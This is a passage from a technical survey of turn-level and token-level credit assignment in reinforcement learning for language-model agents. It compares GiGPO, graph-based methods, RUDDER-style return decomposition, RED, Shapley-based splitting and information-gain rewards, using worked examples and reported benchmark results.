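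Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

It then subtracts the subgroup's mean and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO credit for the trajectory:

Âₜ = Â_trajectory + ω × (Rₜ − mean(R)) / F

Here F is either the subgroup's standard deviation or 1, and ω is the weight of the turn-level part. Feng and colleagues used ω = 1.

The discount matters when an attempt visits the same state twice. In the paper's example, a shopping agent on a results page clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same page and never finds the product. With an illustrative discount of 0.95 and F = 1, the wrong click, the right click and the "next page" click have returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0, which give turn-level credits of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. These credits rank the clicks correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent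 recovered from it.

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld and WebShop, with eight trajectories per group and three runs per method. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with a value network | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 52.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
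| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, F = standard deviation | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

Removing either part of the credit lowered success rates. The extra calculation took 0.54 seconds of an iteration lasting about 363 seconds, or 0.15% (the printed figure of under 0.002% seems to be a mistake). PPO did slightly better than GRPO with the 7B model but much worse on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, so the weakness of value networks in mathematics doesn't apply in every setting.

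### States that occur only once

If a turn's state occurs nowhere else in the group, GiGPO has nothing to compare it with, so the turn-level credit is zero and only the trajectory credit remains. ALFWorld suits GiGPO well because many of its states recur. In Feng and colleagues' runs, fewer than 35% of the distinct states occurred only once. The share of actions taken from such states can be far smaller, because common states account for many actions each. *PGPO* (2026), a related method, reports that this share was 3.2% on ALFWorld and that 81.4% of actions were in subgroups of eight or more.

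Observations repeat less often in command-line work. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained Qwen3-14B on tasks such as extracting data and editing files, where almost every observation can be unique. GiGPO scored below GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates over whole sequences, in seven of nine comparisons. The lack of matching observations may not fully explain this result, because GiGPO without any matches reduces to GRPO and so should lose its advantage but not do worse. GSPO also differs from GiGPO in more than credit assignment.

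Some programs match states by how similar their text is. This finds more matches, but it may also group states that differ in a small detail that matters.

### The same observation after different histories

Two turns can begin with the same observation even if the agent did different things beforehand. An agent standing at a fridge may already be holding the potato it needs, or may still be looking for it. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared GiGPO's credit with the credit from subgroups whose recent histories also matched, and found large differences. Using only the fully matched subgroups would leave few turns to learn from, and the groups would be small and noisy.

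Their method, HGPO, therefore uses nested subgroups. The widest contains all turns with the same current state, the next requires the previous state to match too, and so on. The program calculates an advantage in each subgroup and takes a weighted average. The weight for a subgroup that matches k earlier states is

wₖ = (k + 1)^α / Σⱼ (j + 1)^α

With α = 1 and up to two earlier states, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. HGPO outperformed GiGPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. The accompanying proof assumes that closer matching lowers bias and raises variance, and adds up the variances as if the subgroups were independent. The subgroups share turns, so the true variance can be higher.

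In GiGPO, much of the mismatch that He and colleagues describe as a severe bias should cancel out. Suppose the agent succeeds from the fridge 90% of the time with the potato and 30% without it, and both histories are equally common. The shared baseline is then about 0.6, so actions get about 0.3 too much credit when the agent has the potato and 0.3 too little when it doesn't. This error is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so, as with uniform credit, it adds noise but no bias. The cancellation is incomplete if the program divides by the standard deviation, or if the subgroup includes later visits by the same trajectory, because the action can affect those visits.

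### Rare actions with lucky endings

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that GiGPO can also favour a rare action on the evidence of a single attempt. In one ALFWorld state, seven of eight attempts took the same action, and six of those seven succeeded. The eighth took a different action and also succeeded. If we ignore discounting and normalise by the standard deviation, GiGPO gives each success +0.38 and the failure −2.65. The common action therefore averages −0.05, while the rare one gets +0.38. During training, the share of states with this kind of imbalance rose from 9% to 28%, because the policy concentrates on fewer actions as it improves.

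Li and colleagues also call this a bias, but it is mostly variance. Suppose the rare action's true success rate is 60% and F = 1. With the other seven results unchanged, its credit is +0.125 when it succeeds and −0.75 when it fails, an average of −0.225. The average correctly discourages the action, even though the credit has the wrong sign 60% of the time.

Their correction, ECPO, first averages the returns for each distinct action and pulls the averages towards the mean for the state. If an action occurs n times with an average return Ḡ, and the state's mean is μ, the adjusted estimate is

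(nḠ + κμ) / (n + κ)

With κ = 2, the setting used in the ECPO experiments, the rare action's estimate falls from 1 to 0.917, while the common action's rises from 0.857 to 0.861. ECPO then divides each estimate's difference from the mean by the standard deviation across actions, which undoes most of the adjustment. The rare action's credit is +1.34, compared with +1.40 without the adjustment.

A second component, the variance gate, changes the result in this example. It multiplies the turn-level credit by approximately B/(B + W), where B is the variance in returns between actions and W is the variance within them, and reduces the credit further for states with few visits. Here B is 0.002 and W is 0.107, so the weight is about 0.02, the rare action's turn-level credit falls to +0.03, and the trajectory credit dominates.

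With the 1.5B model, ECPO raised success from GiGPO's 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With the 7B model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. On ALFWorld, the smaller model reached 89.8% with the adjusted averages alone and 89.6% with the gate alone. The averages may help mainly because all uses of an action in a state share one credit, which reduces the effect of luck in individual endings. GiGPO also improved with more trajectories per group, from 71.9% with four to 90.6% with ten, but ECPO stayed ahead at both sizes.

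### Pooling attempts into a graph

GiGPO judges an action by how its own trajectory ended, so a good move in a failed attempt can still look bad. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, estimated that early in training on ALFWorld, 22.0% of the steps in failed trajectories made progress and 65.3% of the steps in successful ones did not. Their method, GraphGPO, merges all attempts at a task into one graph. Each state is a node, and each action is an arrow from one state to the next. The program finds d(s), the lowest total cost of reaching success from state s along any arrows in the graph, including arrows from different attempts. An action of cost c that leads to state s′ gets the reward

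r × β^(d(s′) + c)

where r is the reward for success and β is a number between 0 and 1. The program compares this reward with those of the other actions from the same state and adds the trajectory credit. If a failed attempt reached a state from which another attempt succeeded, the step that led there can now earn credit.

Two states can be equally far from success but have different chances of reaching it. In the two-query example, the agent sometimes answers correctly after either query, so once the group contains a success of each kind, both queries lead to positions one step from success. GraphGPO then gives the two queries the same credit, although their values are 0.8 and 0.4. *MileGPO* (2026) addresses this limitation by adding intermediate credit that can separate states at equal distances. The agent could learn to follow the shortest path every time in a deterministic environment,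 but in a random one that path may have succeeded by luck. The proof that GraphGPO favours moves towards the goal assumes a deterministic environment.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) takes its comparison scores for the 1.5B model from Cheng and colleagues. In those results, GraphGPO succeeded on 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.7% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.9% and 73.8% for GiGPO. The margin is hard to interpret because GiGPO's WebShop score with this model is about nine points lower in Feng's and Li's experiments.

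A graph can provide a signal even when every attempt succeeds, because some routes are shorter than others. *RewardFlow* (2026), another graph method, points out that a graph provides no signal when every attempt fails, since there is no success to measure distance from. GraphGPO also builds a new graph for every update, whereas *TIGPO* (2026) keeps information from earlier attempts at the same task.

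Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, replace the shortest path with an average. Their method, GRAFT, works backwards from the trajectories' outcomes, setting each state's value to the average discounted value of the states that followed it. An action's credit is the change in value, γV(s′) − V(s). With enough attempts and no discounting, this would recover +0.2 and −0.2 for the two queries. They prove that this credit has no more error than GiGPO's or GRPO's, but the proof uses the true values in a deterministic environment, where the change in value equals the advantage by definition. It doesn't show how large the error is when the values are estimated from a handful of attempts.

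Mismatched histories are also more harmful in a graph than in GiGPO. Suppose the agent either picks up a potato or leaves it, then walks to the fridge, where the observation is the same in both cases. A graph built from observations alone has one node for the fridge, and so one value for both situations. If every route to success passes through that node, picking up the potato gets no more graph credit than leaving it. The error now affects the value after the action, so it differs between actions and does not cancel. GiGPO would compare how the two kinds of attempt ended, and with enough attempts it would credit the pick-up.

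## Return decomposition: the theory

Return decomposition, also called reward redistribution, splits a trajectory's final return into one share per step. For a language model, a step can be a token or a turn. Training then uses each share as the reward for its step. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea for tasks with a long delay between an action and its reward, such as some video games.

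### Crediting changes in a prediction

RUDDER trains a network on completed trajectories to predict the final return from the part of the trajectory so far. Let gₜ be the prediction just after action t, and g₀ the prediction before the first action. The share of action t is the change in the prediction:

cₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

The intermediate predictions cancel in the sum of the shares, which leaves g_T − g₀ for a trajectory of T steps. The remaining error, R − g_T, becomes an extra reward at the end. (RUDDER actually gives the first action all of g₁ and doesn't subtract g₀. This adds the same constant to every possible first action, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.)

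With a 0-or-1 outcome reward and a perfect predictor, gₜ is the chance of success after action t. In the two-query example, the prediction starts at 0.6, moves to 0.8 after query A or 0.4 after query B, and ends at 1 or 0.

| Query | Answer | Share of the query | Share of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| A | wrong | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| B | right | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| B | wrong | −0.2 | −0.4 |

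Query A earns +0.2 whether the answer is right or wrong. The credit for a given query no longer varies, and chance in the answer affects only the answer's own credit.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the later shares average zero after any action. They prove that this happens exactly when the expected share is the difference between consecutive action values, which has two parts:

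Q(hₜ, aₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = A(hₜ, aₜ) + [V(hₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first part is the advantage. The bracket is the luck in the environment's reply to the previous action, for instance when a search engine happens to return unusually good results. That luck is settled before the model chooses aₜ, so it acts as a baseline. To compare actions, the learner can therefore average their immediate shares and ignore everything that happens later. (Hindsight ratios use a logarithmic counterpart of the change in value.)

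This is very close to the temporal-difference residual, the credit that GAE gives at λ = 0. The main difference is the predictor. RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the steps in order and carries a memory forward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that consecutive predictions draw on the same memory, so their errors are similar and tend to cancel in the difference. A network that predicts afresh from each state makes less correlated errors, and these show up as spurious rewards. The cancellation isn't guaranteed. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested value networks that also read nearly the same text from one step to the next, yet these networks were poor at ranking next steps.

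A second difficulty, "explaining away", arises when the final state records what happened earlier, because the network can then predict the return from that state alone. For example, an agent may need a key to reach a treasure. If the last screen shows the treasure, the network can predict the return without detecting when the agent took the key, and that action gets no share of the return. RUDDER therefore feeds the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that it has to store important events in memory. The version for Atari games also trains the network to predict the return at every step, which encourages it to detect those events early.

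### Return equivalence and potential-based shaping

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They therefore have the same optimal policies. RUDDER meets a stricter condition, because the shares and the final correction add up to the original return in every trajectory, however bad the predictor is. If the predictor always predicts zero, for example, the whole reward stays at the end.

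The guarantee resembles an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. A careless bonus can change which policy is best. If an agent gets a bonus each time it reaches a certain place, it may do better by walking in circles than by finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

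γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, these additions cancel around any loop. Any choice of potential preserves the optimal policy, and any other kind of added reward may change it unless one assumes more about the environment. (For a particular task, the set of safe changes can be larger. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set.)

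RUDDER's rewards have the same form, with the prediction as the potential. If the potential is zero before the first action and after the last, the added rewards are g₁, g₂ − g₁ and so on, ending with −g_T. Adding these to the original reward R gives exactly RUDDER's shares and its final correction.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of redistribution and argue that it can still be very slow because it keeps the original delayed reward. This objection is weaker when the potential drops to zero at the end of the episode, because the final shaping term then subtracts the predicted return, and a good prediction cancels most of the delayed reward. In that case, RUDDER's contribution is more a way of learning a useful potential from complete trajectories than a different kind of reward.

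Return equivalence also guarantees only which policy is best. A learning rule can still move away from that policy if it uses only some of the redistributed reward.

### When prediction errors matter

Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 after query A and 0.7 after query B, when the true values are 0.8 and 0.4. This could happen if the training data included human demonstrations, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose using, and the demonstrators sent query B mainly when they already knew the answer. Query B would then predict success without causing it, and Zhang warns against treating prediction and causation as the same kind of credit. Trajectories from the current policy avoid this problem if the predictor sees everything the policy saw, because the action then depends only on that history and random sampling.

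With the faulty predictor, query A receives a share of 0 and query B receives +0.1, so the worse query receives more. The totals are still correct because the answer's share makes up the difference. Whether the error affects training depends on how much of the redistributed reward each action receives.

One option is to credit an action with all redistributed reward from its own step onward, including the final correction. The predictions then cancel, as they do in GAE at λ = 1:

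cₜ + cₜ₊₁ + … + c_T + (R − g_T) = R − gₜ₋₁

The query's credit is R − 0.6, the same as before redistribution, so its average is right but it is just as noisy. The answer's credit is R − 0.6 after A and R − 0.7 after B. Neither baseline is accurate, but the gradient is unbiased for any predictor of this kind because gₜ₋₁ uses only the history before action t. A better baseline can help only the actions after the first.

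Giving each action only its own share, as at λ = 0, lowers the variance, but prediction errors then bias the gradient. With the single logistic weight from the earlier example, the faulty shares give an average gradient of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.025 instead of the true 0.1, so training shifts probability towards query B. More trajectories reduce this bias only if they also improve the predictor.

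The bias comes from errors that differ between actions available at the same point. If the predictions are 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, both 0.1 too high, the queries' shares are +0.3 and −0.1, and the gap between them is still 0.4.

RUDDER's theory includes a correction for such errors. It adds the average of all later shares after an action, written κ, which would be zero if the redistribution were optimal. With the faulty predictor,

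κ(A) = 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2

κ(B) = 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.3

Adding these to the shares of 0 and +0.1 gives +0.2 and −0.2, the true advantages. But κ is also unknown. A program has to estimate it by averaging over noisy outcomes, which again brings variance, or by training another predictor, which again risks bias.

### Shares computed after the fact

The argument for crediting an action with all reward from its step onward assumes that the steps' shares of the return are causal, meaning that each share depends only on the history up to and including its own step. A method that reads the whole finished text before dividing the return can violate this assumption.

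Suppose a trajectory ends in a correct answer, and a grader judges that a good query made up for a sloppy answer. It gives the query 1.2 and the answer −0.2. When the answer is wrong, it gives both zero. The shares sum to the return in each case, 1 and 0, so return equivalence holds. But the answer gets −0.2 when it is correct and 0 when it is wrong, so training makes correct answers less likely.

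The query's share no longer works as a baseline, because it is 1.2 or 0 depending on the answer. Crediting every action with all the shares, including those of earlier steps, would remove the bias, but the shares sum to R, so this is uniform credit again.

RUDDER can also use integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, two standard ways of tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer changes in the prediction because the alternatives tend to have higher variance. Another advantage of these changes is that they are causal, while both alternatives use information from later steps.

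Some of their experiments relax this by spreading the final error R − g_T evenly over all steps, which makes early shares depend on the ending. If the last prediction ignored the answer, half of the answer's credit would go to the query, and the answer's own credit would have the right direction but half the right size. An accurate last prediction makes this effect small. A predictor that reads only the past can also be a problem if it has trained on the trajectory it is scoring, because it may have memorised the outcome.

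### RUDDER's experiments

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks. The Choice is the closest of these to the two-query example. The agent picks one of two branches of a tree and then moves through it at random, and each point it visits adds a fixed amount to a reward that arrives at the end. At every delay tested, RUDDER learned to pick the better branch in significantly fewer episodes than learning from complete returns did, which supports the claim that redistribution can reduce variance.

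In the Trace-Back task, only the first two moves matter, and the right ones bring an immediate penalty of 50 and a reward of 150 at the end. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed between 1,000 and 1,200 episodes. The best shaping method needed about 36,000, and a form of Q-learning that passes reward information back through its value estimates needed about 187,000. The Q-learning method took about 14,700 episodes at a delay of six, so its learning time grew roughly with the square of the delay, which doesn't support Arjona-Medina and colleagues' description of RUDDER as exponentially faster. They also note that learning from complete returns solves this task very quickly, but they left it out of the comparison. GRPO learns from complete returns too, so the result has little bearing on whether RUDDER would beat it.

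"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" compares PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, with three runs of each version per game. PPO with RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. The gains were much larger in four games selected for their delayed rewards.

| Game | PPO, final score | PPO with RUDDER, final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
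| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Hero, by contrast, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute this to spurious redistributed rewards.

The Atari agent had some protection against a bad predictor. It mixed advantages from the original and the redistributed rewards, and gave the redistributed ones no weight if the error in the last prediction was at least 20% of the maximum possible. But this check tests only the prediction at the end of a sequence, so the faulty predictor in the two-query example would pass with a perfect score as long as it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

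### Fitting the shares directly

Another family of methods trains a network to assign a reward r̂(s, a) to each step, so that the rewards add up to the return. The network minimises the average squared error

(R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

This requires processing every step of a trajectory for a single outcome. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead samples K of the T steps, adds up their rewards and multiplies the sum by T/K. The paper proves that the average loss then equals the original loss plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within a trajectory. The penalty disappears when K = T. When K = 1 and all trajectories have the same length, each step gets the average of R/T over all trajectories that contain the same state and action, which is known as uniform reward redistribution.

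The penalty is useful because many different sets of rewards can fit the returns equally well. In the two-query example, the network could give query A any reward x, then 1 − x for a right answer and −x for a wrong one, and it could choose a different x for query B. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B would fit perfectly, but they would favour the worse query if each action received only its own reward. With K = 1, A and B get 0.4 and 0.2, which is the right order but half the true gap.

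In exchange, the method loses return equivalence. At K = 1, a right answer always gets 0.5, so the total is 0.9 after A and 0.7 after B, although the actual return is 1 in both cases. If the agent learned to answer correctly after either query, these rewards would still favour A until the network was updated.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move for up to 1,000 steps, with K = 64 and 30 runs per method. It generally outperformed both RUDDER and uniform redistribution. In most tasks it also outperformed a version without the penalty, which suggests that the smoothing helped more than an unbiased fit. These tasks suit the method unusually well because Ren and colleagues created the delayed return by adding up ordinary per-step rewards and withholding them until the end, so a correct set of shares existed from the start. The correctness of a mathematical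 proof, which fails if any one step is wrong, is not naturally a sum of per-step rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) briefly describes an extension that also assigns rewards to whole intervals of time, which could capture steps that matter only in combination.

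## Return decomposition in language models

RUDDER has to train a network to predict the return. Developers who train a language model on human preferences already have a reward model that might serve this purpose. They fit it to pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a single score, R(x, y), and several methods split that score over the response's tokens or sentences. Agents' tasks more often have a checkable answer, and methods for these tasks derive each turn's credit from a learned estimator or from the probability of the correct answer.

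### Splitting a preference score

The method closest to RUDDER is RED, short for reward redistribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, read off the reward model's score after every token of the response and give token t the change:

r̃ₜ = R(x, y≤t) − R(x, y≤t₋₁)

The shares add up to R(x, y) minus the model's score for the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response, so subtracting it doesn't favour any of them. Each share depends only on the text up to its own token, so the shares are causal and pass the previous section's test for unbiased credit.

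With a perfect value network and no discounting, RED would change nothing in PPO. Once RED has assigned the score so far as reward, the remaining return and the value of the current position are both lower by exactly that amount. In the temporal-difference residual, this drop in value cancels the new reward. Any benefit therefore comes from the value network's imperfections. The network now has to learn only the gap between the reward model's running score and the true value, which may be easier.

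Attention-based credit (ABC), from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), divides a response's score among its tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the score. Token t receives αₜR(x, y), where αₜ is its weight and R(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x. The weights sum to 1, so the shares sum to the original score. The shares are not causal, because both the weights and the score depend on the whole response, including later tokens. If a response has 100 tokens with equal weights, and each token is credited with all reward from its own position onwards, the first token gets all of R, the 51st gets half and the last gets 1%. Late decisions therefore get a much weaker signal than early ones. If the weights also change with the language model's choice of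 words, the direction of the update can be wrong too.

SCAR, by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If v(S) is the score of the response with only the segments in S kept, segment i of n receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out segment i, and it gives the segment's average contribution over every order of adding the segments. Suppose an empty response scores 0, the first segment alone scores 0.2, the second alone scores 0.1, and both together score 1. The first segment adds 0.2 if added first and 0.9 if added second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The second segment's share is 0.45. RED considers only the order in which the segments were written, so it would give them 0.2 and 0.8.

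Shapley shares sum to the full response's score minus the empty response's score, but a segment's share depends on later text. Replacing the second segment with one that adds nothing to any score lowers the first segment's share from 0.55 to 0.2. The original second segment raises the reward by 0.8 over the replacement, yet earns only 0.45 more credit. Computing exact shares for n segments also requires scoring 2ⁿ combinations, so long responses need approximations or coarse segments.

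Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that token-level credit is too fine for a noisy score that describes a whole response. They split the score over sentences first. For each sentence, the program makes up to three variants with one word deleted, and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (a vector that represents its content) change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector vᵢ. The program then looks for positive weights βᵢ that satisfy a condition from bargaining theory, βᵢuᵢ = 1, where uᵢ is the dot product of vᵢ with the weighted sum Σⱼβⱼvⱼ. Sentence i receives

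rᵢ = (uᵢ / Σⱼuⱼ) × R(x, y)

A small network divides each sentence's share of the score among its tokens, using positive weights that sum to 1. The token shares add up to the original score and depend on the whole response.

The training code does something slightly different. It multiplies the advantage A of the whole response by a factor for each token:

Aₜ = A × [(1 − m) + m × clip(wₜ / w̄)]

Here wₜ is the token's weight, w̄ is the average weight, m sets the strength of the adjustment, and clipping limits extreme values. Every token in a response gets credit of the same sign, so a bad sentence in a good response still gains probability. The weights also reintroduce a bias that uniform credit avoids. Suppose earlier text has put the response 0.3 above the baseline, and the model chooses between two equally good words whose factors are 1.5 and 0.5. The first gets credit of +0.45 and the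 second +0.15, so training favours the first even though it is no better.

The token network trains jointly with the policy on the loss −E[Aₜ log π]. In a high-scoring response, the network can reduce this loss by shifting weight to the tokens to which the policy already assigned the highest probability, whether or not those tokens contributed to the score.

### Results with preference models

Li and colleagues trained three models with PPO on Nectar, a set of prompts with ranked responses. The last two columns give the percentages of comparisons that each model won and lost against its own starting point, with GPT-4 as judge.

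| Base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, ABC | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 wins–losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins–losses, RED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | 33.5–31.5 | 59.5–20.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 38.0–25.5 | 44.5–31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 | 28.5–22.0 | 33.5–28.5 |

RED raised the reward score in every case, but training also optimizes a reward model's score. When GPT-4 judged the outputs, only the oldest model showed a large improvement. For the other two, wins and losses rose by similar amounts, so the margin between them hardly changed. On summaries of Reddit posts, Li and colleagues found that RED improved the margin for LLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5, but not for LLaMA3.

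They also tried RED with RLOO on LLaMA-7B, and the reward score on Nectar rose from −0.08 to 0.25. RLOO usually treats each response as one action. In that form RED would have no effect, because the tokens' shares add up to the original score minus a constant, which the baseline removes. The redistribution can matter only if their implementation credits tokens separately.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%. It beat ABC by 51.5% to 38.0% and SCAR by about 48% to 43%. When a larger reward model was the judge, it nearly tied with SCAR, at about 46% to 44%.

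Chen and colleagues' ablations only partly support their case against fine-grained credit. The full method beat a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, but it beat a token-only version by only about 49% to 42%. The token-only version also reached a higher final reward than the sentence-only one. However, it was less stable early in training under aggressive settings, so sentence-level credit may be the safer choice despite its lower final reward.

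ABC did worse than plain PPO in Li and colleagues' tests. They attribute this to attention weights that don't reflect what determines the reward model's score. Both sets of results for ABC come from papers that propose a rival method, so they are weaker evidence than a neutral comparison would be.

### Scoring unfinished text

A preference reward model is trained only on complete responses. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, its training loss is −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. This loss does not determine the scores of unfinished responses. RED assumes that these intermediate scores are running totals. The model might instead give lower scores to any text that breaks off, in which case a full stop would receive credit for the sentence before it.

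Even a sensible score for a fragment can differ from its value. Li and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, where the answer begins "Yes". They want the first word to receive the most credit because it determines whether the answer is correct. But a reward model that treats "Yes" as a complete response may give it a low score for being too short, whereas its value is the expected score after the policy has finished the sentence.

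As with RUDDER, such errors add only noise if each token gets all the reward from its position onwards. With a smaller λ in GAE, the errors can bias the credit unless the value network learns to offset them.

Li and colleagues tested how poor redistribution affects RED by adding random noise to every token's share and subtracting the total noise from the last share. RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal spread of the shares. But this noise averages to zero whichever token the model picks, so it can't bias the gradient. A more demanding test would add errors that favour certain wording, such as confident openings.

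SCAR and S2T-RLHF don't need scores for unfinished responses, but they score responses with pieces missing. Deleting a verb may lower the score because the sentence becomes ungrammatical, whatever the verb contributed. S2T-RLHF also fits each influence vector to at most three such deletions. The vector has far more than three components, so the regression's penalty term determines most of them.

### Learned progress for agents

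In *SPA-RL*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025) train a separate estimator to split an agent's outcome reward over its turns. They first fine-tune the agent on expert demonstrations, then let it attempt each training task several times. The estimator, a language model with a small added network, reads the history and the action at step t and outputs a contribution ĉₜ. Training minimises the squared error between the sum of the contributions and the return, the same loss that Ren and colleagues approximated by sampling steps. The estimator outputs the contributions directly, whereas Zhang's summary of SPA-RL describes them as differences between successive progress estimates.

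The contributions are causal, but they add up to the return only as well as the fit allows, and many different splits can fit equally well. The reward for each step is then

rₜ = αĉₜ + βgₜ

where gₜ is 1 if the environment could carry out the action and 0 otherwise. This replaces the outcome reward altogether. No final correction restores the true outcome, so errors in the fit change the goal of training. The second term also pays for every valid action. Like the bonus for walking in circles, it can make a longer trajectory worth more than a shorter one with the same result.

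On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, Llama-3.2-3B solved 106 of 134 tasks (79.1%) with the method and 99 (73.9%) with PPO. It solved 104 without the bonus for valid actions, and also 104 with the bonus but no progress estimates. The bonus alone therefore accounts for five of the seven extra tasks, and the learned decomposition for perhaps two. Across ALFWorld, WebShop and VirtualHome, another household simulation, Wang and colleagues report an average lead of 2.5 points over the best earlier method.

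They overstate the case that PPO needs such help. They assume that every temporal-difference residual is close to zero except near the end of a trajectory, so early actions get almost no credit. That is true if the value network's predictions never change along the trajectory, but with an accurate network, a good early action gets credit immediately.

### The likelihood of the reference answer

When the correct answer is known in advance, a program can measure progress without a separate estimator. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, train search agents with a method called IGPO. After each turn, the program appends a fixed thought saying that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the reference answer. It then scores the answer by teacher forcing: it reads off the probability that the policy gives each token of this fixed text,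 without generating anything new. For an answer of L tokens a₁ to a_L, the score after turn t is

ℓₜ = (1/L) Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | question, turns 1 to t, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

and the turn's information gain is ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on IGPO, defines the signal in the same way. Zhang describes it differently, but what IGPO tracks is the policy's likelihood of one particular answer. The program treats the gain as a fixed reward, so training doesn't directly push the policy to assign the answer more probability.

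IGPO uses the gain as the reward for every turn except the last, which gets the outcome reward. It normalises the gains across all turns in the group, normalises the outcome rewards separately, and credits each turn with the sum of its own reward and all later ones.

Suppose an agent searches three times and then answers correctly. The geometric mean probability of the tokens in the reference answer is 0.05 at the start and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 after the first, second and third searches. Assume that gains in the group have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and that the normalised outcome is +1.

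| Turn | Probability after the turn | Gain | Normalised reward | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First search | 0.20 | ln 4 = 1.39 | +0.98 | +1.86 |
| Second search | 0.20 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.87 |
| Third search | 0.60 | ln 3 = 1.10 | +0.62 | +1.62 |
| Answer | – | – | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The second search found nothing, but its credit is +0.87 because credit includes the rewards of later turns. This is still lower than the credit for the other two searches.

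IGPO is not strictly a return decomposition, because it adds its gains to the outcome reward instead of dividing that reward among the turns. In the example, the gains sum to ln 12, or 2.48, whatever the outcome reward is. They have the form of potential-based shaping, with ℓₜ as the potential, but no final term returns the potential to zero. Before normalisation, IGPO therefore adds a bonus for ending the search with the reference answer likely. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) also uses the likelihood of the correct answer, but takes it from a teacher model and applies potential-based shaping to preserve the best policy. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reports an average rise of 11.8% in exact matches relative to PPO.

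Normalising the gains adds another bias. Subtracting the mean lowers the normalised gain of every search by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. An extra search with a below-average gain therefore reduces the credit of all turns before it. If the mean gain in a group is negative, subtracting it raises the normalised gain of every search, which rewards searching longer.

Wang, Dai and colleagues compared IGPO with GRPO on seven question-answering datasets. They measured F1, which scores the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference.

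| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B, average F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
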